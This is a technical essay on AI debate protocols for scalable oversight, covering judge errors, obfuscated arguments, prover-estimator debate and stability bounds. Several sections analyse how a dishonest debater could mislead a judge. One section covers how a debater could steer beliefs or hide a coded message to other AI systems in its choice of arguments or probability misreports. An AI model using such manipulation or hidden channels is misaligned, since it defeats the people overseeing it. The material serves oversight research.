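The main theorem in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues allows the judge's answers to vary at random, but assumes that the probabilities behind them are correct. At the end of the paper, they ask whether debate could still work if the judge answered some limited set of questions wrongly, and they distinguish between an arbitrary set and a randomly chosen one.

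Arbitrary mistakes can do more damage than random ones because they can cluster. If a subclaim depends on a majority of 10 leaves and the judge is wrong about 10 of the 1,000 leaves in the debate, all 10 mistakes could fall on that subclaim's leaves. If the mistakes are random, the chance that six or more fall there, enough to make a majority wrong, is less than one in a billion. Randomness doesn't help when a single leaf decides the verdict, because a debater who knows where the mistakes are can still steer the debate to one.

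*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a protocol for the arbitrary case, in which the judge may be wrong on any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the total. As before, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it, but Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own on up to a fraction ε of all questions.

If ε is 1% and there are 1,000 leaves, Bob can overrule the judge on ten. When Alice's claim is false, he can correct every mistake that would have helped her. When her claim is true, he can replace correct answers with wrong ones, so she wins only if her argument still holds with ten wrong answers. If a claim needs a majority and the judge accepts 600 of the leaves, Bob can reduce the number to 590, and Alice still wins. If the judge accepts 505, he can reduce it to 495, and she loses. In the debate about prime numbers, Bob needs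 to change only one answer, so he always wins, even if Alice is right and the judge makes no mistakes.

The protocol thus trades completeness for soundness. It makes false claims fail, but it can't establish true claims that depend on every leaf.

The fraction ε also has to refer to some collection of questions. Irving points out that this could be either the questions people normally answer or the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge, which may be very unusual. People could be right about 99% of normal questions while the debates concentrate on the remaining 1%. Researchers can observe which questions the debaters bring, but they would still have to assume that people are usually right about those.

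Bob must also decide before the debate starts which questions he will overrule, and the full list would be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it about each question separately, resetting it every time so that it can't adapt its answers. A random sample of questions would show whether the copy overrules too many. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, which could be very hard. Irving also expects the exact guarantee to weaken when the debaters have limited computing power. UK AISI still lists it as an open question whether prover-estimator debate could let Bob block questions that exploit human bias.

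In a comment on the post, Wei Dai objected that nobody can measure ε by experiment without known right answers to compare with. Dai also gave an example in which the protocol is useless. Suppose the debate is about whether one particular program ever stops, and ε is a fraction of all programs. The questions that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob could overrule the judge on every one of them.

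Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers, which would allow a rough estimate of ε. The other option was to raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing". An ε chosen this way depends on how much protection the system can have while still making progress on useful work, and the judge's true error rate could be higher.

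## No fixed limit on arguments

A coin-flipping protocol fixes how many bits each message may contain, but a debater can make any point that fits in the allotted time. Nobody could list all the possible arguments, and a judge who is rarely wrong may still be wrong about some of them. However, a huge number of arguments isn't harmful in itself, and some guarantees hold however many there are.

### Longer messages in coin flipping

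Message length matters even in coin flipping. The requirement of about log* n rounds applies to protocols in which each of n participants sends one bit per round. Chattopadhyay and colleagues extended it to messages of up to (log⁽ⁱ⁾ n)^0.99 bits in round i. If a protocol within that limit runs for fewer than log* n rounds, minus a constant, some coalition of 1% of the participants can force a result with probability 0.99. If participants can instead send a constant times log⁽ⁱ⁾ n bits in round i, known protocols withstand a fixed share of cheaters in about log* n rounds. Constants aside, the attack works almost up to the message length at which safe protocols become possible. For a million participants, log n is about 19.9, and the attack theorem covers first-round messages of up to about 19.3 bits.

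The attack proof treats every bit as if a separate participant had sent it, and corrupts the owner of each bit it needs. In a one-round protocol with n participants and r-bit messages, it needs about nr/log(nr) bits. Ignoring constants again, that means corrupting 5% of a million participants when r is 1, up to 43% when r is 10, and up to 82% when r is 20. At 25 bits, the method proves nothing because it may have to corrupt everyone.

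Longer messages help honest participants by letting them choose at random among more options. With one bit each, participants in the Lightest Bin protocol choose between two bins, and each round eliminates about half of them. With ten bits, they can choose among 1,024 bins, so one round shrinks the group about as much as ten one-bit rounds. Suppose 200,000 of a million participants are dishonest. The lightest bin holds fewer than 1,000 people, and at least about 690 of them are honest, because the honest participants spread out almost evenly. *Condensing and Extracting Against Online Adversaries* (2024) gives a protocol of this kind with messages of log n bits and a constant times log* n rounds. If 1% of the participants are dishonest, it elects a dishonest leader at most 2.3% of the time.

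In a single round, long messages help much less. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved that, whatever the message length, some coalition on the order of n/√log n can force one of the two results 99% of the time. *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem* (Friedgut, 2026) lowered this to the order of n/log n, the same as for one-bit messages. ChatGPT-6 Astra produced the short proof after Friedgut suggested two tools. But the adversary may not be able to force the result it wants, as in the earlier example where a single announced 0 settles the coin.

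With two participants, message length makes no difference to who can control the coin, because Saks's theorem covers messages of any length.

### Extra options that change nothing

The theorem that one side can always force the verdict doesn't depend on the number of options either. Its proof swaps "for every message" with "there is a message", which is valid for any number of possible messages. The proof does require every debate to end after a fixed number of moves. If a debate could go on forever, there might be no final record for the judge to decide, and so no position to reason backwards from.

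Some moves in a long debate may also be irrelevant. In "Debate is efficient with your time", Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if each side sends one bit per round, a judge who reads at most ℓ bits and makes no mistakes never needs more than 2^ℓ rounds. Such a judge has fewer than 2^ℓ places to look, so a longer debate must contain a round in which the judge never reads either message.

The debaters can leave that round out. The honest debater imagines that the opponent sent a 0, works out what the winning strategy would have replied, and continues from there. The strategy still wins because the opponent could have sent a 0. If the judge reads only ten bits, the debaters can repeat this step to shorten a debate of a million rounds to at most 1,024 rounds.

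For a human judge, the limit is too large to be useful. A page of text takes up about 20,000 bits, and 2 to the power of 20,000 has about 6,000 digits.

Neither theorem limits how much work it takes to find a good move. An honest debater may have a winning strategy that nobody can carry out in practice, and a dishonest one may find a misleading argument by considering enough arguments.

### Searching for an argument that works

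Suppose a debater defending a false claim can think of 1,000 arguments, and each independently misleads the judge with probability 0.001. The probability that none of them works is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the probability that at least one works is about 63%. With 5,000 arguments, that probability rises to 99.3%. To keep it below 5%, the judge's error rate per argument would have to be about 0.00005 for 1,000 arguments and about 0.00000005 for a million.

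A resilience theorem in coin flipping covers every message the rules allow the coalition to send, so it holds even if the coalition searches for the most effective one. No similar guarantee exists for a judge, because nobody can check the judge's reaction to every possible argument.

The 63% figure assumes that the arguments are independent, which real ones usually aren't. If all 1,000 are rewordings of the same point, they succeed or fail together, and the probability that at least one misleads the judge stays at 0.1%. If they form 20 such groups, independent of each other, it is about 2%. Dependence can also help the liar. If exactly one argument in every thousand misleads the judge, a complete search is certain to find it. An error rate of 0.001 per argument can therefore give the liar anywhere from a 0.1% to a 100% chance of success, and a designer would have to know how the judge's mistakes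 cluster to narrow that range.

The debater also has to recognise a misleading argument before using it. If it can't tell which arguments mislead, it will succeed 0.1% of the time, however many it considers. Suppose it has a rough model of the judge that flags 90% of the misleading arguments but also 5% of the others. About 1.8% of the flagged arguments are then misleading, which is 18 times better than chance but far below 63%. Training with an AI judge can give the debater a much better model of the judge.

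The honest debater can search too. Suppose it can consider 500 replies to the liar's argument, each with an independent 1% chance of correcting the judge. All 500 fail only 0.66% of the time. To have the same 63% chance of finding an argument that misleads the judge and has no working reply, the liar would have to consider about 150 times as many arguments. If the honest debater considers another 500 replies, that number grows by another factor of about 150. Under these assumptions, refuting a lie takes far less search than finding one that can't be refuted.

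But the assumptions favour the honest debater. Some misleading arguments may have no reply that anyone could find. If one in a hundred misleading arguments is like this, a liar who can recognise them has a 63% chance of finding one among 100,000 arguments, however long the honest debater searches for a reply. The calculation also assumes that the honest debater can reply, but a liar who speaks last faces no reply. A coalition gets the same advantage from speaking last in a round of coin flipping.

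### Flaws that nobody can find

Some arguments have no findable reply, at least in mathematics. In "Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate", Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain an example that Barnes published in 2020. It works because showing that a number has factors can be much easier than finding them.

If 91 were prime, 2 to the power of 90 would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime. This calculation proves that 91 has factors without revealing that they are 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test uses a refined version of this idea and works quickly even on numbers with hundreds of digits. No published algorithm for ordinary computers can efficiently find the factors of such numbers, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this.

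Now suppose Alice multiplies two random 1,024-bit primes and claims that the product is prime. She defends her claim by splitting the range of possible factors into two halves and saying that neither half contains a factor. Bob runs the Miller–Rabin test, so he knows that she is wrong about at least one half. But he doesn't know which, and when he picks one to dispute, she splits it the same way.

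The range that could contain the smaller factor is so large that the debaters need about 1,000 halvings to reach a single number. If Bob picks halves at random, the debate will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will side with Alice. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. But in the debate about counting primes, Bob could calculate the true counts and see at once which half to dispute.

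The forcing theorem still holds here. Bob has a winning strategy, which is to choose the half that contains the factor at every step. He could follow it if he had unlimited computing power to find the factor first, but he loses without that power.

In this case, Bob could show the judge the result of the Miller–Rabin test instead of looking for the factor, but other false claims may not have such a shortcut. The judge also cannot take Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because if the number were prime, a dishonest Bob could make the same objection and Alice would defend her claim in the same way. If the judge favoured Alice whenever Bob failed to find the flaw, obfuscated arguments would win, but favouring Bob in those cases would defeat many true claims.

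Obfuscation depends on Alice's freedom to choose how to split a claim, since another split might expose the flaw. The problem also arises outside number theory. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments arose naturally in the earlier experiments that Barnes described, which suggests that training could lead debaters towards them. They give the example of an AI system that writes software which fails in a way neither it nor the reviewing system can locate. They designed prover-estimator debate to reduce the problem of obfuscated arguments.

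### Learning how to win

A debater may also miss a winning strategy because it doesn't know how the judge will react. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier theory largely ignored this problem by assuming that debaters already know the judge's rule. They doubt that AI systems will surpass people by solving the hardest computational problems. They think it more likely that AI systems will have learned facts about the world that people haven't, so they treat learning as the central question.

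In Lechner and colleagues' model, questions arrive one at a time. A Proposer gives an answer and argues for it, a Responder replies, and the judge delivers a verdict. The debaters know only a set of rules that the judge might be following. They see each verdict but never the correct answer. The researchers count how many of the Proposer's answers are wrong.

In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and the Proposer has two possible arguments. The judge gives the right answer after the decisive argument, whatever the Responder says, but adopts whichever answer the Responder names after the other. The Proposer doesn't know which answer is right or which argument is decisive, so it has four combinations of answer and argument to try. If the Responder always names the opposite answer, every wrong combination loses, and the Proposer finds the right one after 1.5 losses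 on average.

But if the Responder always agrees with the Proposer, a wrong answer with the weak argument wins every time. The Proposer starts with that combination a quarter of the time and then has no reason to change, so the expected number of wrong answers over T debates is at least T/4.

Even a Responder that always agrees satisfies a standard objective, minimizing the number of defeats in the worst case. In that case, the Proposer always has the right answer and the decisive argument, so the Responder loses every debate whatever it does, and every strategy is equally good by that standard. Lechner and colleagues propose to count only the defeats that the Responder could have avoided, which they call its *regret*. They prove that the number of wrong answers never exceeds the two debaters' combined regret. Training that rewards a Responder for each debate it wins would also discourage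 it from agreeing, so the example is mainly a warning about worst-case guarantees.

The difficulty arises even in this example, where each debater has only two possible messages, and it grows with the number of arguments. If the Proposer had 1,000 arguments and only one were decisive, it would have 2,000 combinations to try and would lose about 1,000 debates on average before finding the right one. With no limit on the number of arguments, the expected number of losses would also have no limit, unless the debater could learn from experience which kinds of argument the judge finds decisive.

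Xinyi Chen and others (2024) and Buzaglo and others (2025) studied debates with too many arguments to list. They gave the debaters a tool that searches for the best argument and proved that repeated play then approaches an equilibrium on average. Lechner and colleagues point out that these results assume the equilibrium answer is correct, and that the debaters never have to learn how the judge decides.

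Competition can get in the way of learning. Another of Lechner and colleagues' examples has one question whose answer the debaters have to learn, and endless others whose answer they already know. To defend the known answer against a hostile Responder, the Proposer has to guess an arbitrary argument that differs from question to question. It guesses wrong half the time, so it can't guarantee that it will lose fewer than half of its debates. A Proposer that keeps guessing at the unknown answer has the same worst-case guarantee as one that learns it, so it counts as optimal even if it is wrong half the time forever. Debaters that cooperate to find the right answers make at most one mistake.

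Lechner and colleagues conclude that cooperating debaters deserve more study. However, their cooperating debaters all aim to answer correctly, and an opponent in AI debate is meant to provide a check when nobody can be sure that the debaters have that aim.

Wrong verdicts can also harm learning disproportionately. In one example, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average if the judge is always right, however many questions they answer. If an average of k verdicts are wrong, they make at least 1.5k mistakes on average. More generally, let d be the largest number of mistakes that the best deterministic debaters can be forced to make when the judge is always right. For every d, there is a set of possible judges for which k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to kd.

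A learner who sees answers that are meant to be correct does much better. If k of them are wrong, it makes about k mistakes plus an amount that grows only with the square root of k. Its error rate therefore approaches that of the answers it learns from, whereas the debaters' error rate may remain several times the judge's.

### Choosing among winning arguments

Coin-flipping theory evaluates a protocol by the single bit it produces, and the messages are not needed afterwards. A debate also leaves a record of arguments, and the judge may come to believe things unrelated to the verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study how a debater could influence these other beliefs without making the verdict less accurate.

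Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater arguing that it is may also want the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. If any of several sets of evidence would prove that the bridge is unsafe, the debater can pick the one that hints at poor maintenance. The verdict is still right, and every statement may be true. Holland and colleagues cite Hu and others (2026), who found that language models can manipulate beliefs without telling direct lies.

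The choice of argument can also carry a coded message, and having more good arguments to choose from allows a longer message. For example, a debater with 1,024 equally good arguments can convey ten bits by choosing one of them, because there are 1,024 strings of ten bits.

Holland and colleagues illustrate this with a program that has to find any one marked entry in a long list. One half of the list contains three times as many marked entries as the other. The program tries entries at random and returns the first marked one it finds. Its answer is always correct, but anyone who sees the answer's position can guess which half has more marked entries and be right 75% of the time. If the program could choose where to look, it could favour one half to signal something else.

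The analysis measures how much a debater can convey using the protocol in which Alice states the probability of each next bit and Bob may object. The hidden variable Q is +1 or −1. Alice estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if Q is +1 or subtracts it if Q is −1. As before, T is the number of steps, K measures how much the result changes when the probabilities shift, and d is 150K, rounded up.

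Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is less than 1/(16d), Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the procedure itself ends in a 1. Their proof uses the stricter meaning of K, which also covers shifts that depend on the history. With K = 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2,400, or about 0.0004. Bob accepts a misreport this small because he objects only if Alice's figure differs from his own estimate by at least 0.0033.

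Meanwhile, the record reveals more and more about Q. Holland and colleagues prove that this information grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until it nears a ceiling set by the initial uncertainty about Q, which is one bit if both values were equally likely at the start. The theorem requires every step to have a probability between 0.01 and 0.99, because a step that is almost certain can carry little information about Q.

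Counting the 1s shows where Δ²T comes from. Suppose each step is equally likely to produce a 0 or a 1, and Δ is 0.0004. Over T steps, the misreports raise or lower the expected number of 1s by ΔT, depending on Q. The chance variation in that number is about half the square root of T, so it grows more slowly than the shift. Someone who guesses Q from whether there are more 1s than 0s will be right 53% of the time after 10,000 steps, 79% after a million, and more than 99.9% after 20 million.

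When K is 1, with the constants in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 20 million questions is also about where the protocol starts to save the judge work. The work needed to settle a dispute and the number of steps needed to reveal Q both grow with K², so this match holds for other values of K. A procedure long enough for the protocol to be worthwhile is therefore also long enough to reveal Q almost completely, if most of its questions divide people fairly evenly. In a close majority vote, however, K grows with the square root of T, and the permitted Δ shrinks so fast that Δ²T stays below one millionth, so almost nothing leaks this way.

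The measure covers all the information in the record, whether or not the judge notices it. A person would be unlikely to notice 8,000 extra 1s among 20 million bits, but another AI system that knew the code could count them. The theorem is therefore better evidence of a hidden channel between AI systems than of influence over people. The bridge example is more relevant to influence over people, but it has no accompanying theorem on how far a choice of evidence can change a judge's beliefs.

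An objection by Bob can reveal Q at once. If Alice bases her estimates on 1,000 samples, her honest figures are multiples of 0.001. A stated probability of 0.7504 must then be 0.750 plus 0.0004, because subtracting 0.0004 from a multiple of 0.001 cannot give 0.7504. Anyone who knows the code can therefore see that Q is +1.

Holland and colleagues propose a sliding-window check as a partial defence. Bob may also object if Alice's figures over the last W steps have been consistently too high or too low. The judge then questions people about all W steps and compares the average error with 1/(4d√W). Random errors partly cancel in an average, so a longer window can expose smaller misreports. Holland and colleagues prove that Alice wins at most one time in 150 if she shifts every figure by at least 1/(d√W), and that an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least three times in five.

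By the paper's formula, testing a window of 256 steps takes more than 11 billion human answers. With K = 1, the theorem rules out none of the misreports below 1/2,400 unless the window is longer than that. A window of 10,000 steps lowers the limit to about 0.00007, but misreports just below that would still let a reader guess Q correctly about 72% of the time after 20 million steps.

Alice could also avoid the check by shifting her figures up on even steps and down on odd ones if Q is +1, and doing the reverse if Q is −1. Her errors would cancel out over any even number of steps, but a reader who knew the pattern could still recover Q. Holland and colleagues say that the check limits only the strategy they studied and doesn't keep the record confidential. They also suggest restricting access to the record, shortening debates or changing how precisely debaters state probabilities, but each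 measure's effect on the accuracy of verdicts would need separate study.

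## Sensitivity to hidden errors as a replacement for influence

Influence, the quantity behind most coin-flipping bounds, is a probability over random moves by the other participants. But the truth values of an argument's subclaims aren't random. An honest debater defending a true claim presents subclaims that are mostly or all true, and a competent liar presents a similar argument with a few hidden errors. An average over random truth values gives almost no weight to either case.

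Suppose a claim holds only if ten subclaims are all true, so the aggregator is AND. If independent fair coin flips set the truth values, a given subclaim decides the result only when the other nine are all true, which has probability 1/512. In an honest argument for the claim, all ten subclaims are true, so each one is certain to decide the result.

Influence can even rank aggregators in the wrong order for sensitivity to hidden errors. Each subclaim has an influence of about 8% in a majority vote over 99 subclaims, but only 2⁻⁹⁸ in an AND of the same 99. Yet a single error overturns the AND when all 99 subclaims are true, while the majority vote survives any 16 errors when only 66 are true.

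Making each random subclaim true 99% of the time would only partly repair the measure. A subclaim in the AND of ten would be decisive with probability 91%, which is much closer to the truth. But in the majority vote, a single subclaim would almost never be decisive, even though a liar could overturn the result by getting 17 subclaims wrong together. A measure suited to debate has to cover sets of errors, including sets that a liar changes each time so that no single subclaim looks suspicious.

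### Fractional block sensitivity

Let z be the list of truth values that Alice gives for her subclaims. A set B of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if changing all the values in B changes the conclusion. The *fractional block sensitivity* at z is the optimum of a linear program that gives each sensitive block a weight w_B:

maximize Σ w_B, with w_B ≥ 0 and, for every subclaim i, the weights of the blocks containing i adding up to at most 1.

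This is a packing problem, in which a liar fits in as many overturning sets of errors as possible without overloading any subclaim. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) pairs it with a hitting problem, in which an inspector gives each subclaim a weight tᵢ:

minimize Σ tᵢ, with tᵢ ≥ 0 and, for every sensitive block B, the weights of the subclaims in B adding up to at least 1.

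The total weight of a packing is never more than the total weight of a solution to the hitting problem. The weights tᵢ of the subclaims in each block sum to at least 1, so Σ w_B is at most the sum of w_B·tᵢ over every block B and every subclaim i in it. The weights w_B of the blocks containing any given subclaim sum to at most 1, so that larger sum is at most Σ tᵢ. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the two optima are equal.

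In the majority vote with 66 of 99 subclaims true, the smallest sensitive blocks are the sets of 17 true subclaims. Spreading weight evenly over these sets gives a packing of 66/17, or about 3.9. An inspector who gives each true subclaim a weight of 1/17 gets the same total, so 66/17 is the optimum. Li and colleagues round this sensitivity to 4, the limit for a large vote with two thirds of the subclaims true.

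For an AND of n true subclaims, each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. Giving each a weight of 1 solves both problems, so the sensitivity is n. But if Alice argues that the AND is false because one particular subclaim fails, the sensitivity is only 1, since her argument depends entirely on that subclaim and the inspector knows to check it.

Fractional weights matter because they allow an inspector to accept a chance of finding an error instead of requiring certainty. If the weights had to be 0 or 1, the packing problem would count disjoint blocks, which *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) defines as block sensitivity. In the majority example, only three blocks of 17 fit into 66 subclaims. The hitting problem would then give the number of subclaims an inspector must check to be certain of the conclusion, which is 50. Checking just one at random exposes a false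 conclusion about a quarter of the time.

Fractional block sensitivity also measures *stability*. An aggregator is ρ-stable at a given set of correct answers if errors of at most ε in each subclaim's probability change the conclusion's probability by at most ρε. This resembles the K-Lipschitz condition, but it applies to one split at a time and allows correlated errors. Suppose that, for each sensitive block B, there is probability ε·w_B that the wrong answers are exactly those in B. Then no subclaim is wrong with probability above ε, and the conclusion is wrong with probability ε·Σ w_B. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe, the smallest possible ρ is therefore the fractional block sensitivity.

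### Prover-estimator debate

Stability first appeared in prover-estimator debate, where Bob only estimates probabilities and doesn't have to find the flaw in Alice's argument. In each round, Alice splits a claim into q subclaims and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one subclaim for the next round and bets that Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. The judge answers the last subclaim.

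Each round also tests whether Bob is consistent. A trusted source of randomness draws answers to the subclaims from Bob's probabilities, and the aggregator turns them into a conclusion. Alice gains if this conclusion differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round.

With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, the stakes rise from 1/256 for Alice's first answer to 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and finally 1. Suppose the right answer is yes, Alice gives it, and Bob puts the probability of a yes at 0.6 instead of 1. His error of 0.4 lowers Alice's expected first reward by 0.4/256. If he then gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims, they contradict his 0.6, and the contradiction reduces his reward by 0.4/64.

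To avoid that loss, Bob must give probabilities that together imply 0.6. Because the conclusion is 4-stable, he must be wrong by at least 0.1 about some subclaim, and Alice picks that one. He can continue the lie with errors of 0.025 and then 0.00625 (0.4/64), but the judge exposes the last error at full stake. Whenever Bob stops lying, he loses at least four times what the lie gained him.

The protocol also prevents a dishonest Alice from winning with an obfuscated argument just because Bob can't locate its flaw. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't improve on those odds for any subclaim she picks, so she gains nothing on average by betting in either direction.

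But Bob could give the same ten estimates when all the subclaims are true. He would then be wrong by only 0.1 about each, but if he treated the ten possible errors as mutually exclusive, his estimates would imply that the AND of the subclaims is certainly false. An honest Alice would need a more stable argument to defend a true claim like this. Stability is needed only for completeness, because Bob's guarantee against false claims also holds for unstable arguments.

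In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of stability. The original limited the errors in Bob's *conditional* probabilities, his estimates for each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. The corrected version limits the errors in his *marginal* probabilities, his overall estimates for each subclaim. In the majority vote with 66 of 99 subclaims true, suppose no conditional probability is wrong by more than 0.1. The errors are then nearly independent, and the 17 or more needed to reverse the majority occur together in only about one case in 5,000. If the limit applies only to the marginal probabilities, Bob can concentrate the errors in the same cases and make the conclusion wrong 39% of the time.

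The corrected condition is therefore harder for an honest Alice to meet. The original theorem assumed ρ = 1/2, but with marginal probabilities ρ must be at least 1 if any set of errors could change the conclusion, because being wrong about that whole set with probability ε changes the conclusion's probability by ε. The guaranteed share of correct answers also fell, from 1 − 4ε to 1 − 5ε.

The guarantee covers only the average over a distribution of questions, so Alice could be wrong on a few of them every time. The size of the Bob in the proof also grows as q·2^(3q), because he has to represent a probability for every combination of q answers. For a majority of nine subclaims with six true, the sensitivity is only 3, but 2^(3q) is already about 134 million. For 99 subclaims, this Bob would be too large to exist. The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find him. UK AISI suspects that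 the proof's exponential-time algorithm is necessary, and asks for a proof or a counterexample.

It is also unclear how often real arguments are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making a claim stable by voting over many independent pieces of evidence, but the protocol doesn't check that the pieces are independent. If they share a source, a single mistake can affect them all. UK AISI adds that most real arguments have at least one unstable step, such as an initial interpretation of the question that, if wrong, makes everything after it wrong. It asks for threshold theorems that would show how to make unstable arguments stable, much as error correction makes computers reliable.

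### Sampling a subclaim

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 handles the same class of stable problems without requiring Bob to estimate anything. Besides the aggregator, the rules fix the number of levels d and a limit ρ. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and gives a truth value for each. These values must imply her answer to the current claim.
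2. Bob solves the hitting problem for those values. If the optimum is above ρ, the argument is too fragile and Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/Σ tⱼ, and the next round is about that subclaim.

After d rounds, the judge answers the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

Suppose Alice has to show that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption. If she says 66 do, the sensitivity is 3.9, which is within a limit of 4, and Bob picks one of the 66 at random. If she says 50 do, the sensitivity is 50, which is over the limit, and she loses at once. Bob can prove that an argument is too fragile by showing a packing with a total above ρ, so he can't defeat a sound argument with a false objection.

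Under this limit, with ρ = 4, Alice needs at least 66 supporting papers to argue for the assumption, and at least 66 non-supporting papers to argue against it. If the true number of supporting papers is between 34 and 65, she loses even with the right answer, unless she finds another way to split the claim. Li and colleagues consider such a restriction natural, because an argument based on fuzzy human judgments shouldn't depend on any single one.

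To prove that a lie gets caught, suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false, and let B be the set of subclaims for which she gave false values. Correcting all the values in B would change the aggregator's output from her answer to the right one, so B is a sensitive block. Its subclaims therefore have a total weight of at least 1, while all the subclaims together have a total weight of at most ρ. Bob picks one from B with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice then has to defend another false answer one level down. After d levels, she is defending a false leaf with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, and a judge who makes no mistakes rejects it.

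With ρ = 4 and d = 3, each run catches a lying Alice with probability at least 1/64, so she survives 293 runs with probability at most (63/64)²⁹³, just under 1%. This holds even if she adapts her argument between runs, since Bob makes new random choices each time. The judge answers at most 293 questions, although a tree with 99 subclaims at every split has 970,299 leaves. If Alice's claim is true and she can answer every subclaim in a sufficiently stable tree, she wins every run.

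Sensitivities multiply from level to level, so an argument can include an occasional fragile step. If one of the three levels is an AND of ten and the other two each have a sensitivity of 4, a run catches a lie with probability at least 1/160, and 735 runs are enough. But if every level is an AND, there is no improvement. In the debate about prime numbers, each split into two halves has a sensitivity of 2, so ten levels give a probability of 1/1,024, the same as when Bob picks halves by tossing a coin.

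Li and colleagues point out that Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her subclaims, not which of them are false. For an aggregator as simple as a majority vote, an ordinary program could therefore calculate the weights and make the random choices, and the protocol would work with one AI system and no opponent. For a complicated aggregator, the hitting problem may be much harder, because 99 subclaims can form up to 2⁹⁹ blocks.

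This guarantee holds for each question separately, and the same Bob works against every Alice. Prover-estimator debate has neither advantage, but its guarantee against false claims doesn't require a fragility check.

### Why fewer questions aren't enough

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking questions. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every leaf is a different question, determining the conclusion with an error of at most ε takes at least (1 − 2ε)·ρᵈ questions. This holds even if the judge sees the whole tree and has an honest Bob's help. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.01, the minimum is 63 questions, and the protocol uses 293.

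The proof uses the packing problem. The sensitivity of the whole tree is at least ρᵈ, because every light sensitive block of subclaims contains equally light blocks that can be chosen at the next level down. If a sensitive set of leaves is drawn at random, in proportion to the weights of an optimal packing, each leaf is in the set with probability at most 1/ρᵈ. A checker who asks m questions therefore hits the random set with probability at most m/ρᵈ, so there is at least one particular sensitive set that the checker hits with probability at most m/ρᵈ. Reversing the judge's answers to that set would change the right conclusion, but the checker would usually not notice.

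The bound resembles an attack theorem in coin flipping, with a set of errors in place of the coalition. For every way of checking the tree, some set of errors is hard to find. The bound depends only on how easily errors among the subclaims can overturn the conclusion, not on how many subclaims there are.

### When the judge is wrong once in a hundred times

Li and colleagues model the judge as an oracle that makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that the judge errs independently on 1% of questions. An honest Alice then loses each run with probability 1%, even if Bob's random choices are fair. A rule that condemns Alice for a single loss in 293 runs catches 99% of liars, but it also condemns an honest Alice with probability 1 − 0.99²⁹³, or about 95%.

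A better rule would condemn Alice only if she loses more than a certain share of the runs. Let e be the highest error rate on any question, and let s = ρᵈ. An honest Alice loses a run with probability at most e. A lying Alice reaches a false leaf with probability at least 1/s, and the judge then decides correctly with probability at least 1 − e. In the worst case, the judge makes no mistakes on her true leaves, so she loses with probability (1 − e)/s. A threshold between the two rates exists if

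e < (1 − e)/s, which means e < 1/(s + 1).

With s = 64, the judge's error rate must be below 1/65, or about 1.54%. Close to that limit, the number of runs becomes very large. The last column gives the number needed to keep the chance of a wrong verdict to about 1% for honest and dishonest Alices alike:

| Judge's highest error rate | Honest Alice loses at most | Lying Alice loses at least | Runs needed |
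|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% of runs | 1.56% of runs | 650 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.55% | 1,900 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.55% | 9,000 |
| 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.54% | 2.1 million |

At an error rate of 1.5%, the protocol needs more answers than the tree has leaves.

The condition would be much weaker if the error rate were known and equal for all questions. A lying Alice would then lose as many runs to mistakes on true leaves as an honest one, and she would always lose more runs in total as long as the judge was right more than half the time. With a 1% error rate, about 1,600 runs would be enough. But Alice chooses how to split her claims, so she could choose true subclaims on which the judge never errs.

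Reducing the judge's mistakes takes fewer human answers than tolerating them. If five people answer each leaf question and each errs independently 1% of the time, their majority is wrong about once in 100,000 questions. The original rule then works again. Over 293 runs, an honest Alice has only a 0.3% chance of being condemned, and the whole procedure takes 1,465 human answers instead of 9,000.

Stability makes systematic errors harder to exploit, even though voting doesn't remove them. In the tree of majority votes with a limit of 4, a lying Alice needs at least 17 false subclaims at each split. She is therefore safe in every run only if the judge is wrong about at least 17³ = 4,913 leaves in the right places, whereas one misjudged leaf is enough in a tree built from ANDs.

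### Proofs by a single system

The robust computations that Chen and colleagues study give the same kind of protection without a debate, because their result can be false only if more than a fraction ε of the judge's answers are wrong. In their most efficient protocol, the AI system records every question for the judge with its answer and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it cannot change the record later. It then proves that the computation gives the claimed result if the recorded answers are right. The verifier opens 2/ε entries at random and asks the judge those questions.

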